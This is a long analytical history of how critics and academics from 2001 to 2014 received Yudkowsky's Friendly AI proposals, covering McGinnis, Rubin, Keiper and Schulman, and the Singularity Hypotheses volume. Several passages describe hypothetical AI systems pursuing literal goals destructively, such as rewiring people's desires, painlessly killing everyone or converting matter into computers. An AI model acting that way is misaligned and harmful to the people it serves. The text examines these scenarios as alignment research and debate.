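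Yudkowsky had also rejected relinquishment in *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that its advocates should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons as a test case, since these have few or no civilian uses. He warned that a ban would give the lead to states and groups less likely to care about Friendliness. McGinnis cited this part of the document but credited it to the Singularity Institute without naming Yudkowsky.

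### Public money and peer review

McGinnis wanted the government to pay for Friendly AI research. He admitted that officials did not know enough to write requirements for it. It was also hard to offer a prize without a clear description of the finished product. He therefore recommended funding the research the way the US National Institutes of Health fund medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would compare proposals and choose those that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

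McGinnis believed that he differed here from the Institute, which seemed to him to want the government to stay out. Yudkowsky did oppose regulation, and he had no faith in a review board of "elderly but distinguished scientists". He asked why a committee that could not solve the problem of AI would solve the problem of Friendliness. But he objected to a board that would force its ideas on every project, whereas a funding panel can only refuse money, which a team can then seek elsewhere.

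Yudkowsky also recommended "selective support", which meant picking the technology one likes and trying to accelerate it. McGinnis's programme is publicly funded selective support. In the note explaining his disagreement with the Institute, McGinnis cited its sections on regulation and relinquishment but not the next section, whose position was largely the same as his.

McGinnis partly acknowledged a weakness in the proposal. If nobody can describe a finished Friendly AI, the panels will have trouble judging which projects bring one closer. Scientists are better placed than officials to work out what one would look like, but in 2010 they had no agreed test either. Yudkowsky had warned that elevating any one theory would be "poisonous to continued progress", and a panel might do so unintentionally by funding what its members already understood.

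McGinnis also supported the spending because he expected AI to help governments analyse the effects of other new technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology, and to act as "a fire alarm" for dangers that people would miss. Yudkowsky had similarly predicted that a Friendly AI with a reputation for fairness would make political discussion less biased. McGinnis's argument supports AI in general, however, and faster progress in AI could leave less time to make it safe. He hoped that machines from the friendly programme would keep a lead in computing power and help guard against other machines. A modest, inexpensive programme would have difficulty staying ahead of companies that expected large profits, or of the Pentagon's research agency, which by his account was already spending billions.

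Wikipedia's article *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* later reported McGinnis's plan in its section on public policy and quoted the sentence about peer-review panels.

### What McGinnis meant by "friendly"

McGinnis defined friendly AI in several ways that do not quite match. In a note, he gave the Institute's goal as an AI that seeks to eliminate "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He then suggested a weaker definition, an AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom "through either malevolence or stupidity". In another note, he asked for a machine that "will not autonomously decide to harm humans". In the main text, he asked for one that will not use its autonomy to become a danger to mankind.

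The first of these was Yudkowsky's quick summary for human listeners. In the same passage he said that he had still not answered the question of what constitutes Friendly behaviour. McGinnis mistook the summary for a definition, which is easy to do when reading quickly.

Of McGinnis's own versions, only the one in the main text clearly rules out the AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. That AI is not malevolent, and it is hardly stupid, since it does what it set out to do. Arguably it never decides to harm anyone, because it decides to build computers and people die as a result. The gap in the other versions is odd, because McGinnis thought that indifference to human welfare was the greatest problem.

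McGinnis explained the absence of malice much as Yudkowsky did. Evolution favoured animals that put their own welfare first, and a machine need not share that history. But McGinnis allowed that malice could arise if programmers created AI through a "tournament of creation" in which versions defeat one another, or if a will to power emerged from some line of research. Yudkowsky also thought that evolving whole populations of AIs would make Friendliness substantially harder, but he doubted that a competition based on cognitive tests would produce selfishness. He expected it to produce a machine whose highest goal was solving test problems.

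McGinnis departed furthest from his source when he wrote that indifference is "much more easily cured" than malevolence, because programmers can make a machine weigh human values in its decisions. Most of *Creating Friendly AI* is about how to do that, and the example of Hibbard's smiling faces had shown how badly a reasonable first attempt might go. McGinnis said he was leaving aside any detailed programme for Friendly AI, which made it easier for him to be optimistic.

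McGinnis also favoured using robots on the battlefield. The American military had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He argued that robots are less vulnerable than soldiers to chemical and biological weapons, and that an army with no soldiers to protect can use less deadly force. He acknowledged that this might seem to conflict with friendly AI, but answered that such weapons do not require human-level intelligence. His definition also allows them, since a robot that kills on orders has not "autonomously" decided to harm anyone.

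Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that would behave very differently. If put to work on nanotechnology, it would enthusiastically help with defences while "flatly refusing" to develop weapons, so a defence ministry that paid for Friendly AI in his sense might be dissatisfied with it.

### Rubin on machines that learn from people

The political scientist Charles Rubin wrote *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) for The New Atlantis. Like Wallach, he used "Friendly AI" as another name for moral machines in general, and he discussed Yudkowsky together with Wallach and Allen. He quoted *Creating Friendly AI* at length, including its list of frequently asked questions.

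Rubin began with the point everyone agrees on, that machines should not destroy humanity, but he thought it gave a machine far too little guidance for its everyday decisions. He then quoted a fuller definition from Yudkowsky, which begins "Intuitively". On this definition, a Friendly AI does what people ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, and causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration. Rubin noted that the definition let individuals decide for themselves what is good, and he saw John Stuart Mill's liberalism in it.

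Rubin's first objection concerns behaviour. Yudkowsky did not want to copy human motives, so a machine might be friendly for reasons quite unlike a person's, just as a robot's smile need not work like a human one. Rubin inferred that only behaviour mattered to Yudkowsky. But then somebody must say which behaviour is friendly, and Yudkowsky had hoped to leave that moral content open. Without it, Rubin argued, a machine that learns morality has nothing definite to learn.

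Yudkowsky did define Friendliness by external behaviour, but he thought motives mattered too. He wrote that internal behaviours "are as much our concern as external actions", because the actions come from them. He also thought people can recognise friendly behaviour without defining it. He pointed out that almost anyone can tell a computer mouse from a keyboard, even if a clever arguer could twist a description of one to fit the other. People could therefore teach a machine by judging cases, much as they teach children.

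This answers the objection as Rubin put it, but not a harder version of it. The machine is given a limited number of judgements and has to extend them to new cases. Yudkowsky argued in 2008, against Hibbard, that any set of examples fits an enormous number of rules. Something in the machine must favour the right one. His answer in 2001 was that the AI should learn the reasons behind people's judgements as well as the judgements, but he had not worked out how to teach it those reasons. Rubin was right to press the point, because the content has to come from somewhere even if nobody writes it out as a list.

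Rubin quoted Yudkowsky's view that content is only a very small part of the design, and argued that the rest could not do without it. He was less fair about how the AI would be taught. Yudkowsky had written that, with an excellent architecture, "it may be theoretically possible" to do without a formal theory of content if programmers simply answered the AI's questions. Rubin presented this as Yudkowsky's plan, although Yudkowsky wrote two sentences later, "In practice, this will never happen," because nobody could design such an architecture without also having strong ideas about content.

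### Inherited disagreement

The second objection follows from the first. If machines learn morality from programmers, Rubin asked, what qualifies programmers to teach it? Most have never taken a course in ethics, and they disagree about right and wrong as much as anyone else. A machine that learned from them would inherit the moral confusion of its time and have much more power than they do. Rubin doubted that it was enough for a machine to be "no more unreliable a friend than a human being".

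*Creating Friendly AI* contains an answer that Rubin did not discuss, in a section headed "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". The programmers would only start the process, and the AI would then look past their personal opinions to what human minds have in common. Yudkowsky argued that each person's selfishness favours a different person, so the selfish parts mostly cancel out when the AI combines everyone's attitudes, while altruism points in roughly the same direction in everyone and adds up. He compared this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser.

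He gave the example of two children with a candy bar. The boy wants all of it, and the girl wants to split it equally. A compromise halfway between their proposals would give the boy

(1 + ½) ÷ 2 = ¾

of the bar. Yudkowsky thought that this was plainly unfair, since it rewards the boy for making a greedy claim. If 95 per cent of humanity agrees that equal shares are fair, the other 5 per cent do not change the result by each demanding everything. As for Rubin's question about standards, Yudkowsky required the result to be at least as good as any solution a living human could develop.

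The candy bar is an easy case because only one of the children is trying to be fair. In many moral disputes, both sides are. Yudkowsky suggested that such disputes may depend on facts, and imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want to prevent accidents, so statistics could settle the matter. But he admitted that he invented the planet because he could not think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in those terms. People who reason carefully and know the same facts may still disagree, and combining their views will then not produce one answer. Rubin's doubt therefore remains in a different form, though he was wrong that the machine would simply copy its programmers.

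### Superior judgement or malfunction

In his third objection, Rubin supposed that the designers succeed and the machine becomes morally better than people. It would then sometimes do things that look wrong to them, and, like children judging an adult, they would be unable to tell advanced kindness from a malfunction. The machine could show them its inputs and calculations, but no one would live long enough to read them all. Rubin asked whether a decision's apparent wrongness would count for or against the machine. He suggested that a friendly AI might even destroy humanity, and that if it made a speech, it would say that this was for our own good.

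The last step goes too far, because Yudkowsky's model rules out involuntary death. If a machine began to exterminate people, they would know it had failed, whatever it told them.

Rubin had found a real difficulty in less extreme cases. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the right thing "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong". Once people expect a machine to be right when everyone else is wrong, they can no longer take their disagreement with it as a sign that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky proposed to build trust through "wisdom tournaments", tests in which the AI has to make correct moral decisions with half its mind shut down, false information in its memory and bugs deliberately added to its code.

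Somebody has to know the correct decisions to mark a tournament, so it can show that a machine is robust in cases people already understand, but it cannot confirm a judgement that is better than anyone's. People do trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, partly because they can see later whether the patients recovered, but moral decisions often have no such result to check.

### The robots of *R.U.R.*

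Much of Rubin's essay is about *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play, which premiered in Prague in January 1921 and introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory sells artificial workers all over the world, and the workers rebel and kill every human except one. Yudkowsky thought such stories silly, because resentment is an emotion that humans evolved in tribal politics. Rubin replied that Čapek was more interested in the makers' motives, many of which seemed kind.

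He found five ideas of a friendly robot in the play. The company advertises a worker that obeys without complaint. Its director wants robots to free humanity from labour, and its bookkeeper wants robots that will sell. A visitor, Helena Glory, wants robots to be people's equals. She persuades a scientist to make several hundred of them more human, and one of these starts the rebellion. At the end two robots fall in love, and the last man alive sees them as a new Adam and Eve.

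The designers left out pain, presumably so the robots would work harder, and the robots then damaged their own bodies. Here the play supports Yudkowsky as much as Rubin, because Yudkowsky had also complained that short lists of rules leave things out. Neither could learn from a play how a real machine would behave.

Rubin's main argument applies even if machines never rebel. He thought people want responsible machines so they can be less responsible themselves. The better the machines work, the more people will depend on them, until it becomes hard to say what people are for. He called the moral machine "a safe slave" and noted that owning slaves is bad for the masters' character.

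The word "slave" does not suit *Creating Friendly AI*, because Yudkowsky hoped to create an independent mind and gave Martin Luther King as his example. Such a mind would, if anything, make the problem of dependence worse, since people would find it even easier to leave decisions to someone wiser than themselves. His remedy was to let people choose, and he pictured "pedestrians" who turn down advanced technology and keep their rights, perhaps with the whole Earth as their inheritance.

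A machine that lets individuals decide what is good for them has no grounds for objecting if nearly all of them choose idleness. Rubin argued that this choice could itself be bad for people. A closer reading of Yudkowsky would not have changed Rubin's mind, because the two disagreed about what makes a life good. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's later objection to living as the pets of superintelligent computers is part of the same dispute.

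### Ice cream and a gunman

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman responded to Rubin in the same issue of The New Atlantis with *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. They shared most of his doubts but were less patient, calling the Friendly AI theorists' apparent ignorance of two thousand years of ethics "frankly astonishing". They quoted *Creating Friendly AI* without naming it.

They start their account of the theory badly, writing that its supporters thought robots "just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent", and that Yudkowsky's advanced machines would be utterly unconcerned with wiping people out or reforming them. Yudkowsky thought that neither benevolence nor malevolence would appear by default. He feared precisely the machine that was unconcerned with people, and without that fear Friendly AI seems unnecessary.

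They mainly argue that designers could not guarantee ethical behaviour without knowing which ethical system is best. The designers would first have to "solve all of ethics", which would probably require solving philosophy, and that would require a complete theory of everything.

Keiper and Schulman illustrated this with a robot babysitter. A child asks for a bowl of ice cream. Because the child wants it and it causes no involuntary pain or death, the robot should apparently say yes. But fat and sugar carry health risks, and so does a diet with too little fat. Perhaps the child has already eaten dinner, or is terribly sad and nothing else will help. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether to use force, and how much. The case of a child who wants to climb a tree is even harder, because taking risks may be vital to growing up.

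In their other example, one person holds a gun to another's head and is squeezing the trigger. An armed robot has a split second to act, and all it can do is shoot the gunman. Whether it shoots or not, somebody dies against their will. Keiper and Schulman then changed the details so that the gunman might be a police officer, or the victim might be about to attack others, or might be a scientist who has gone mad and claims to have a cure for cancer that they have not shared. Better predictions would not settle such cases, because the question is how to value the outcomes.

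The demand for a guarantee is the weak part of the argument. Human babysitters answer the question about ice cream in a few seconds, without settling any open questions in medicine, and most children come to no harm. Yudkowsky asked for a machine that could handle any moral problem as well as a human could, and he wrote, "Nothing in this world is perfectly safe." He partly invited the misunderstanding with several pages on what a perfectly Friendly AI would do, though he presented them as an exercise to do before considering what was feasible. Still, a superintelligence's mistake might affect everyone permanently, not just one family, as a babysitter's would. The more power the machine has, the more reasonable it is to ask for something close to a guarantee.

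The ice cream example also reveals a gap that Keiper and Schulman did not quite identify. Volition-based Friendliness defers to what individuals want, but adults do not treat a small child's wishes as final. Yudkowsky had seen the difficulty. He quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a society where nobody may interfere with a self-aware citizen without consent, and inserted "defined how?" after both "self-aware" and "consent". He called this kind of question the "fine detail" of Friendliness content, though such questions make up most of a babysitter's job.

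In discussing the gunman, Keiper and Schulman wrongly accused Yudkowsky of treating pain and death as absolute moral wrongs. He wrote that an AI which killed someone would usually count as unfriendly but that there might be "extenuating circumstances", and he warned programmers against marking any action as absolutely undesirable. His machine could weigh one death against another. The definition gives no weights, however, and he expected the machine to find them by reproducing how humans reason about such cases. If people who reason well disagree about the gunman, Rubin's second objection applies again.

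Keiper and Schulman ended by arguing that a being without longings very similar to ours cannot sympathise with us, and so "cannot be our friend." That may be true of friendship in the ordinary sense, but the capital F in "Friendly" marked a different sense. A machine could predict that people would hate to lose their freedom, and give this great weight, without wanting freedom for itself. It is fair to ask whether that amounts to understanding, but people could be safe even if the question were never answered.

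### The comparison with Asimov

Keiper and Schulman write that Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness is "almost identical to Asimov's first two Laws." The First Law forbids harm by action or inaction, and the Second requires obedience unless it conflicts with the First. In their version of the definition, a friendly being does what you ask, causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and tries to do something about such things when it sees them happening.

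They assembled this version from the definition that Rubin quoted and a passage describing volition-based Friendliness. From the definition, they dropped "Intuitively" and the condition about not hurting anyone else. The result does resemble Asimov's laws, with a prohibition on harm, a duty to step in and a duty to obey.

But the word "involuntary" matters more than Keiper and Schulman allowed. Yudkowsky asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with full understanding. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to do this, but on Yudkowsky's model the patient's wish could make it permissible. The First Law would also require a robot to stop people from taking up dangerous sports, whereas a Friendly AI would have to respect their decision.

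Keiper and Schulman reported what they saw as the main difference, that Yudkowsky wanted machines to follow the rules willingly and in spirit, but they did not mention that the machine could revise the rules. Yudkowsky called descriptions such as fulfilling people's requests "interim results, not the ultimate bedrock of Friendliness", whereas the laws of Asimov's robots are permanent. The charge is therefore a fair comment on the working definition, but it misses what was new in the project.

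They also misclassified Yudkowsky's objection to the laws. They borrowed a list of four common criticisms from the AI theorist J. Storrs Hall and put Yudkowsky, "in some sense", with the critics who think the laws are unfair to robots. His objection was practical. He thought rules imposed on an unwilling machine would need endless further rules to protect them.

The third criticism on the list could have been more useful to them. It is that the laws might work too well, as robots move from protecting individuals to protecting humanity as a whole. A machine with nearly unlimited power that tries to do something about every involuntary harm might end up as the Sysop that Yudkowsky described, policing all the matter in human space. Yudkowsky regarded that as a possible good outcome. Keiper and Schulman, who worried about liberty in a world run by machines, did not mention it.

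### Objections to the later texts

By 2011 *Creating Friendly AI* was ten years old, and Yudkowsky had asked people five years earlier to link to his newer chapter. The essayists' choice of the older text was understandable, because the Institute kept it on its website, where McGinnis had read it in March 2010. But the later texts affect their objections in different ways.

The comparison with Asimov holds up worst, because coherent extrapolated volition has no list of forbidden harms and no duty to obey, and a machine built on it would not follow a request that rested on a mistake. The proposal also partly answers the question about the ice cream, since the machine would work out what the child would want if the child knew more and had grown up. The 2008 chapter would have shown Keiper and Schulman that Yudkowsky expected catastrophe from machines that nobody had intended to be hostile.

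The gunman is still a problem for Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, under which the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If they do not agree about the gunman, the AI does nothing and he fires. Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence that shapes humanity's future, which might have prevented the confrontation long before. But it would also face conflicts in which doing nothing favours one side.

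Rubin's worry about superior judgement also still applies. Yudkowsky's measure of the "distance" between people and their extrapolated wishes shows that he knew of the problem, and his Last Judge could refuse an outcome that looked terrible. But the judge would still have to decide whether the machine had failed or the judge did not understand the outcome.

Proponents did not claim to have resolved moral disagreement. Three years after the essays, Muehlhauser and Bostrom still listed the inconsistency of human behaviour among their open problems.

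## The 2012 volume Singularity Hypotheses

McGinnis and the essayists in The New Atlantis wrote about Friendly AI from outside. *Singularity Hypotheses* gave proponents of Friendly AI space in an academic book, along with invited comments from other people on what they wrote. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, edited the book with the philosophers Johnny Søraker, Eric Steinhart and James Moor, the machine ethicist whom Wallach later met in Puerto Rico. Its copyright date is 2012, but the hardcover did not come out until April 2013.

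Critics had mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds" and pseudo-science. Eden and colleagues wanted it restated as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They put fifteen questions to economists, computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and futurists, and described the book as a collection of the responses.

None of the fifteen questions is about what goals a machine should have. The closest is about how a singularity might affect society. The book's contributors brought in Friendly AI, which does not fit the editors' aim very well because it is mostly a proposal about what to build, with a warning about what will happen if people build something else, rather than a forecast that can turn out to be false.

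Even the book's forecasts are hard to refute. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue in the second chapter that there is a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100. If 2100 arrives without it, they could still say that the chance had been substantial. They also avoid assuming that computers will keep getting faster at the old rate or that AI progress will speed up, which makes their argument less vulnerable but gives critics fewer trends to check.

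### Contributors and commentators

Steinhart's online table of contents, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists 21 commentaries on 17 of the 20 chapters. In one chapter, Loosemore and Goertzel argued that an intelligence explosion is probable, although both rejected the Singularity Institute's conclusions about the danger. They had in mind machines that think a hundred or a thousand times faster than people, and they thought the faster ones might produce a thousand years' worth of science in one year. Their only absolute requirement was a machine clever enough to understand its own design. The futurist Peter Bishop replied in his commentary that a machine might not need to understand itself to build a better one, since people might build such a machine without understanding their own design.

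At least four of the twenty chapters had an author from the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser wrote one with Anna Salamon and another with Louie Helm, Joshua Fox wrote one with Yampolskiy, and Yudkowsky wrote one alone. Three of these are in the five-chapter part on "concerns about artificial superintelligence". Yudkowsky also wrote the commentary on a chapter by two sceptics, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti.

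A reader could easily have missed that Muehlhauser, Salamon, Helm and Fox were all affiliated with the same institute. It changed its name while the book was in production, so the first three appear under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Fox under the Singularity Institute. In their overview, the editors identify only Muehlhauser and Salamon as being from the Institute.

The Institute's writers could also approach academics themselves. In the LessWrong post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, Muehlhauser thanked someone called Kevin for suggesting that he send the editors an abstract. That the editors printed these chapters shows that they thought the subject worth debating, but not that they agreed, since they gave the last part of the book to sceptics.

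### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky's contribution, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, appears to be a shortened reprint of his 2008 chapter. It has the same opening, tank story and distinction between philosophical and technical failure, but is about 14 pages long instead of 38. Its references omit Good's 1965 article on the intelligence explosion, which suggests that the original's discussion of how quickly a machine might improve itself was cut.

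Yudkowsky's text was already old. Its most recent reference is from 2004, and Hibbard replied to a draft of it in June 2006. Eden and colleagues were still gathering material in 2011, so his supposed response to their questions was about five years older than the book's other new work. He had more recent writing to offer, since Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 2011 paper of his.

### Allen's commentary

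Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, responded to Yudkowsky in "Friendly Advice?". He took Yudkowsky's message to be that people should be neither terrified of superhuman AI nor naive about the difficulty of making it "nice". He read Yudkowsky correctly on the difficulty. The part about not being terrified comes from what Yudkowsky calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a powerful machine will do something, such as build enormous cheesecakes, just because it can. But Yudkowsky also argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal might have a reason to use the matter people are made of, and he was very worried about that.

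Allen said that the warnings about choosing the wrong target and about trusting a system outside the conditions it was tested in "can hardly be faulted" but were no more practical than telling an investor to buy low and sell high. This criticism applies to the idea as well as the chapter, because Yudkowsky had not published a working method in 2001, 2004 or 2008. It also contradicts Russell and Norvig, who had sent students to the 2008 chapter for details on designing a Friendly AI. The warnings are still useful for rejecting bad designs, such as a machine that gets its reward from a fixed program for recognising smiles.

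Allen was less fair about the tank story. He thought that if it was a warning against relying on backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, it was hardly new. But Yudkowsky's lesson was about any program that learns from examples. Even a warning about backpropagation alone would not have been redundant, since AI researchers soon came to rely on the method more than ever.

Allen's best question starts from Yudkowsky's remark that programmers who know only the mathematics of probability can build an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets. Allen called this facile and asked whether the same mathematics could discover "nice" AI, and if not, why not. One answer is that observations can correct a theory of orbits. If a program predicts that Mars will be in one place and a telescope shows it in another, the program can revise its estimate. No similar observation shows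 whether an action was nice, so somebody must first say what would count as evidence of niceness. Yudkowsky would probably have agreed, but the hardest part of the work would still remain.

Allen also objected to the idea that engineers choose a target, use a rigorous theory to select a design and then build it. He wrote that real engineers start from existing designs and repeatedly test and refine them, with no guarantee of reaching the best result. This describes engineering more accurately than Yudkowsky's account does. But testing and refinement work only if people survive the failures, so this is largely the same disagreement about timing that Yudkowsky had with Halevy in 2001.

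Allen complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing after 2004. Many books and articles had appeared since then, some proposing specific designs for well-behaved machines, and Allen wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of them were on the right track. Yudkowsky's draft dated from 2006 and could not have discussed a book from 2009, but he could have updated it, and readers of a new book were entitled to expect that. The complaint applies only to this old text and not to the Institute's work in general, since Muehlhauser and Helm cite a good deal of recent machine ethics in the same volume, including *Moral Machines*.

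Allen was also annoyed that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a time when the AI is superhumanly intelligent, without explaining how it got there. He called this a jump "straight to sci fi". The objection results partly from the shortening, and other chapters supply some of the missing explanation. Loosemore and Goertzel describe how a human-level machine could become much more capable by running on faster hardware and copying itself once it had learned a skill. But they take the human-level machine as given, and nobody in 2012 could describe in any detail how AI would reach that level.

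This matters because Allen thought the risks depended on the route to superhuman AI. A machine that reasons explicitly from principles might fail differently from one whose behaviour emerges from learning. A superhuman AI descended from self-driving cars might pose different risks from one descended from military robots. This criticism concerns the idea itself, so it would apply equally to an updated chapter. It means that a general warning cannot identify which failure engineers should guard against, though it does not refute the claim that good values will not appear by default, which covers cars and weapons alike. Yudkowsky partly accepted that the route matters when he and Bostrom argued elsewhere that Bayesian methods were safer than artificial evolution.

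### The Golem Genie

The Institute's more substantial contribution on values was Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*. They posted the abstract on the book's blog in November 2011. They later retitled the Institute's own copy *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* to avoid the vaguer term "Singularity".

Muehlhauser and Helm use the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. They avoid "superintelligent" because people tend to assume that someone intelligent will have other good qualities too, so the word makes a machine sound as though it might also be wise or honest. They cite J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may be more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. But whatever explains that pattern in humans need not be present in a machine.

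They then ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that announces it will return in fifty years. The reader must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If the reader has nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They call this genie a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, for instance polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

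The genie has *superpower*, so it can achieve its goals by methods nobody expected, and *literalness*, so it recognises only precise instructions and does not fill the gaps with common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm think a superoptimizer would be similar, because common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that a designed mind might lack.

The thought experiment depends on a stronger claim than "might." It assumes a genie that is always literal and cannot be corrected. Engineers would try to build a machine that was not literal, and Loosemore thought they could succeed. The thought experiment is therefore a good test of whether a moral theory is complete, but it gives no evidence that real machines would behave like genies.

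Muehlhauser and Helm run several theories through this test:

| Goal given to the machine | What they think it might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want something easy |
| Obey a rule against harming humans | Exploit the vagueness of "harm" and "humans" |
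| Learn ethics from examples | Learn the wrong principle from a coincidental pattern |

They admit they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They list about a dozen more, including Kant's, and invite readers to test those themselves.

### Desire satisfaction, step by step

The third goal in the table sounds the most respectful of people. Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants really happens, so the machine cannot meet the goal by deceiving anyone. They give two reasons why the goal might still lead the machine to change people.

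People's desires conflict. In an invented example, Ann and Ben each want a garden and each want to be the only chess champion in town. The machine can provide both gardens but only one championship, so it can satisfy at most three of the four desires, or 75 per cent. If it rewires both of them to want only to lie on the ground, it satisfies two out of two, or 100 per cent, without having to make any gardens.

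The designers might then tell the machine to count satisfied desires instead of calculating a percentage. Rewiring would score two, and leaving people alone would score three. But the machine could give Ann and Ben a hundred desires each, one for lying on the ground during each of the next hundred minutes, and score 200.

The other reason is that one person's preferences can be inconsistent. If Ben prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, then whichever drink he has, he would prefer another. No world can fully satisfy these preferences, so the machine does better by replacing them.

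Hibbard's 2014 rule of judging a plan by the values people had before the plan changed them would probably prevent the rewiring. But it would not settle the chess dispute or Ben's choice of drink, and it could tie the machine to whatever people want at the moment. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore refuted the simplest form of the theory, and went on to recommend a related but more sophisticated theory.

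The argument against maximising pleasure has a different weakness. It relies on readers finding a universe of tiny happy minds repellent, but someone committed to the view that pleasure is the only good could accept that universe. One reader of the draft on LessWrong asked for a citation for the claim that most people would object. They probably would, but that shows what people want and does not prove that the theory is morally wrong.

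Readers disagreed about the genie. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher called it a clever thought experiment and treated it as an argument for an "AI-pocalypse". Some of LessWrong's mostly sympathetic readers thought the genie seemed forced, or pointed out that it almost disappears once the discussion of particular theories begins.

### How well people know what they want

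If no existing theory works, designers might ask people what they value, but Muehlhauser and Helm use psychology to argue that the answers would be unreliable. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Very few of the men noticed. Some praised the smile of the woman in their hand when they had chosen a woman who looked solemn.

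They also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere only, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he used his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, and answered that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Other studies had found that people's moral judgements change with the smell of the room.

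These results are a problem for any plan in which a young AI learns what is right mainly by questioning its programmers. But they are weaker evidence than Muehlhauser and Helm need. A man who cannot explain his preference between two strangers may still know that he wants his children to live. The experiments also do not show that human values are complex, since people could be bad at reporting even fairly simple values.

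Their evidence for complexity comes from studies of how brains make choices. Neuroscientists have found neurons in primates whose firing rates reflect how valuable each available action seems. At least two systems contribute to these values. A "model-free" system repeats whatever worked before, while a "model-based" system predicts the possible results of actions and plans accordingly. The two can conflict, which may be one reason people's choices are inconsistent.

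### Extrapolating values

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend extrapolating people's values, and they cite Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as one such proposal. They start from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In their examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she did not, and a sociopath reads about altruism and wishes he cared about others. Extrapolated values might be simpler and more consistent than people's current ones.

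They hope that extrapolation would also bring people closer together. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. When both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge. The example assumes an answer that billions of people would dispute. Somebody has to decide what counts as knowing more, and that decision could determine much of the result.

They also admit that they do not know which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, or how far those values would agree. They say that Yudkowsky's phrase about people having "grown up farther together" seems especially vulnerable. A LessWrong reader complained that the draft spent a long time on the problem and very little on solutions, and then "just ends".

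Muehlhauser and Helm suggest one specific piece of research, toward a program that uses neuroscience to predict when habit has overruled planning. Suppose that a woman passes a bakery every morning. On seven mornings out of ten she buys cake out of habit, and on the other three she stops to think and decides against it. An existing type of program treats inconsistent choices as random slips around a stable preference, so it would probably infer that she prefers cake. The proposed program would discount the seven purchases and infer that she would rather not eat cake.

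This is much closer to the practical guidance that Allen had asked for. It also questionably assumes that people's planned choices are the ones they would endorse on reflection. That seems right for the cake, but a man might help strangers out of habit and carefully plan a fraud. The program would then discard his habit of helping, which is the better part of his character.

### Vallverdú's reply

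In his commentary on this chapter, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú accepted the term "machine superoptimizer" and almost nothing else. He said there was "not a single concept, line or idea related to ethics" that he could accept.

Vallverdú argued that ethics has no universal foundation. Every community has its own rules, based on cultural decisions, so nobody can discover the "true values" that a machine should follow. This objection only partly applies to Muehlhauser and Helm, who explicitly set aside whether morality is objective. They were looking for what people would want on reflection, which could exist even if there are no moral truths. But the objection does apply to their hope that those wishes would converge. Vallverdú allowed that researchers could describe a small set of widely shared values statistically, which might be enough to stop a machine from killing everybody but not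 to determine how it should run the world.

He also complained that they had ignored the body. In his view, a creature's body determines how it experiences the world and limits what it can want, and emotions are a basic part of any rational being. Superoptimizers with different bodies would therefore have an ethics of their own. If he was right, people would have even less reason to expect kindness by default, and it would be much harder to install. But as with Keiper and Schulman's point about sympathy, the answer is that a machine might respect people's wishes without sharing their feelings. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made a similar point earlier in the book with the example of chess programs, which pursue a goal very effectively without being conscious.

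## Popular science books and articles, 2005–2014

Most readers who encountered these ideas offline did so through popular science. Ray Kurzweil, J. Storrs Hall and James Barrat, none of whom was on the Singularity Institute's staff, each wrote a book that discusses how to keep superintelligent machines from harming people. Kurzweil trusted society to shape the machines, Hall expected the machines to become good as they became intelligent, and Barrat doubted that anyone would solve the problem in time.

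### Kurzweil's trust in society

Kurzweil's best-selling *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that people will merge with their machines. He was only partly an outsider, since his website had published *What is Friendly AI?* in 2001 and he served as a director of the Institute from 2007 to 2010.

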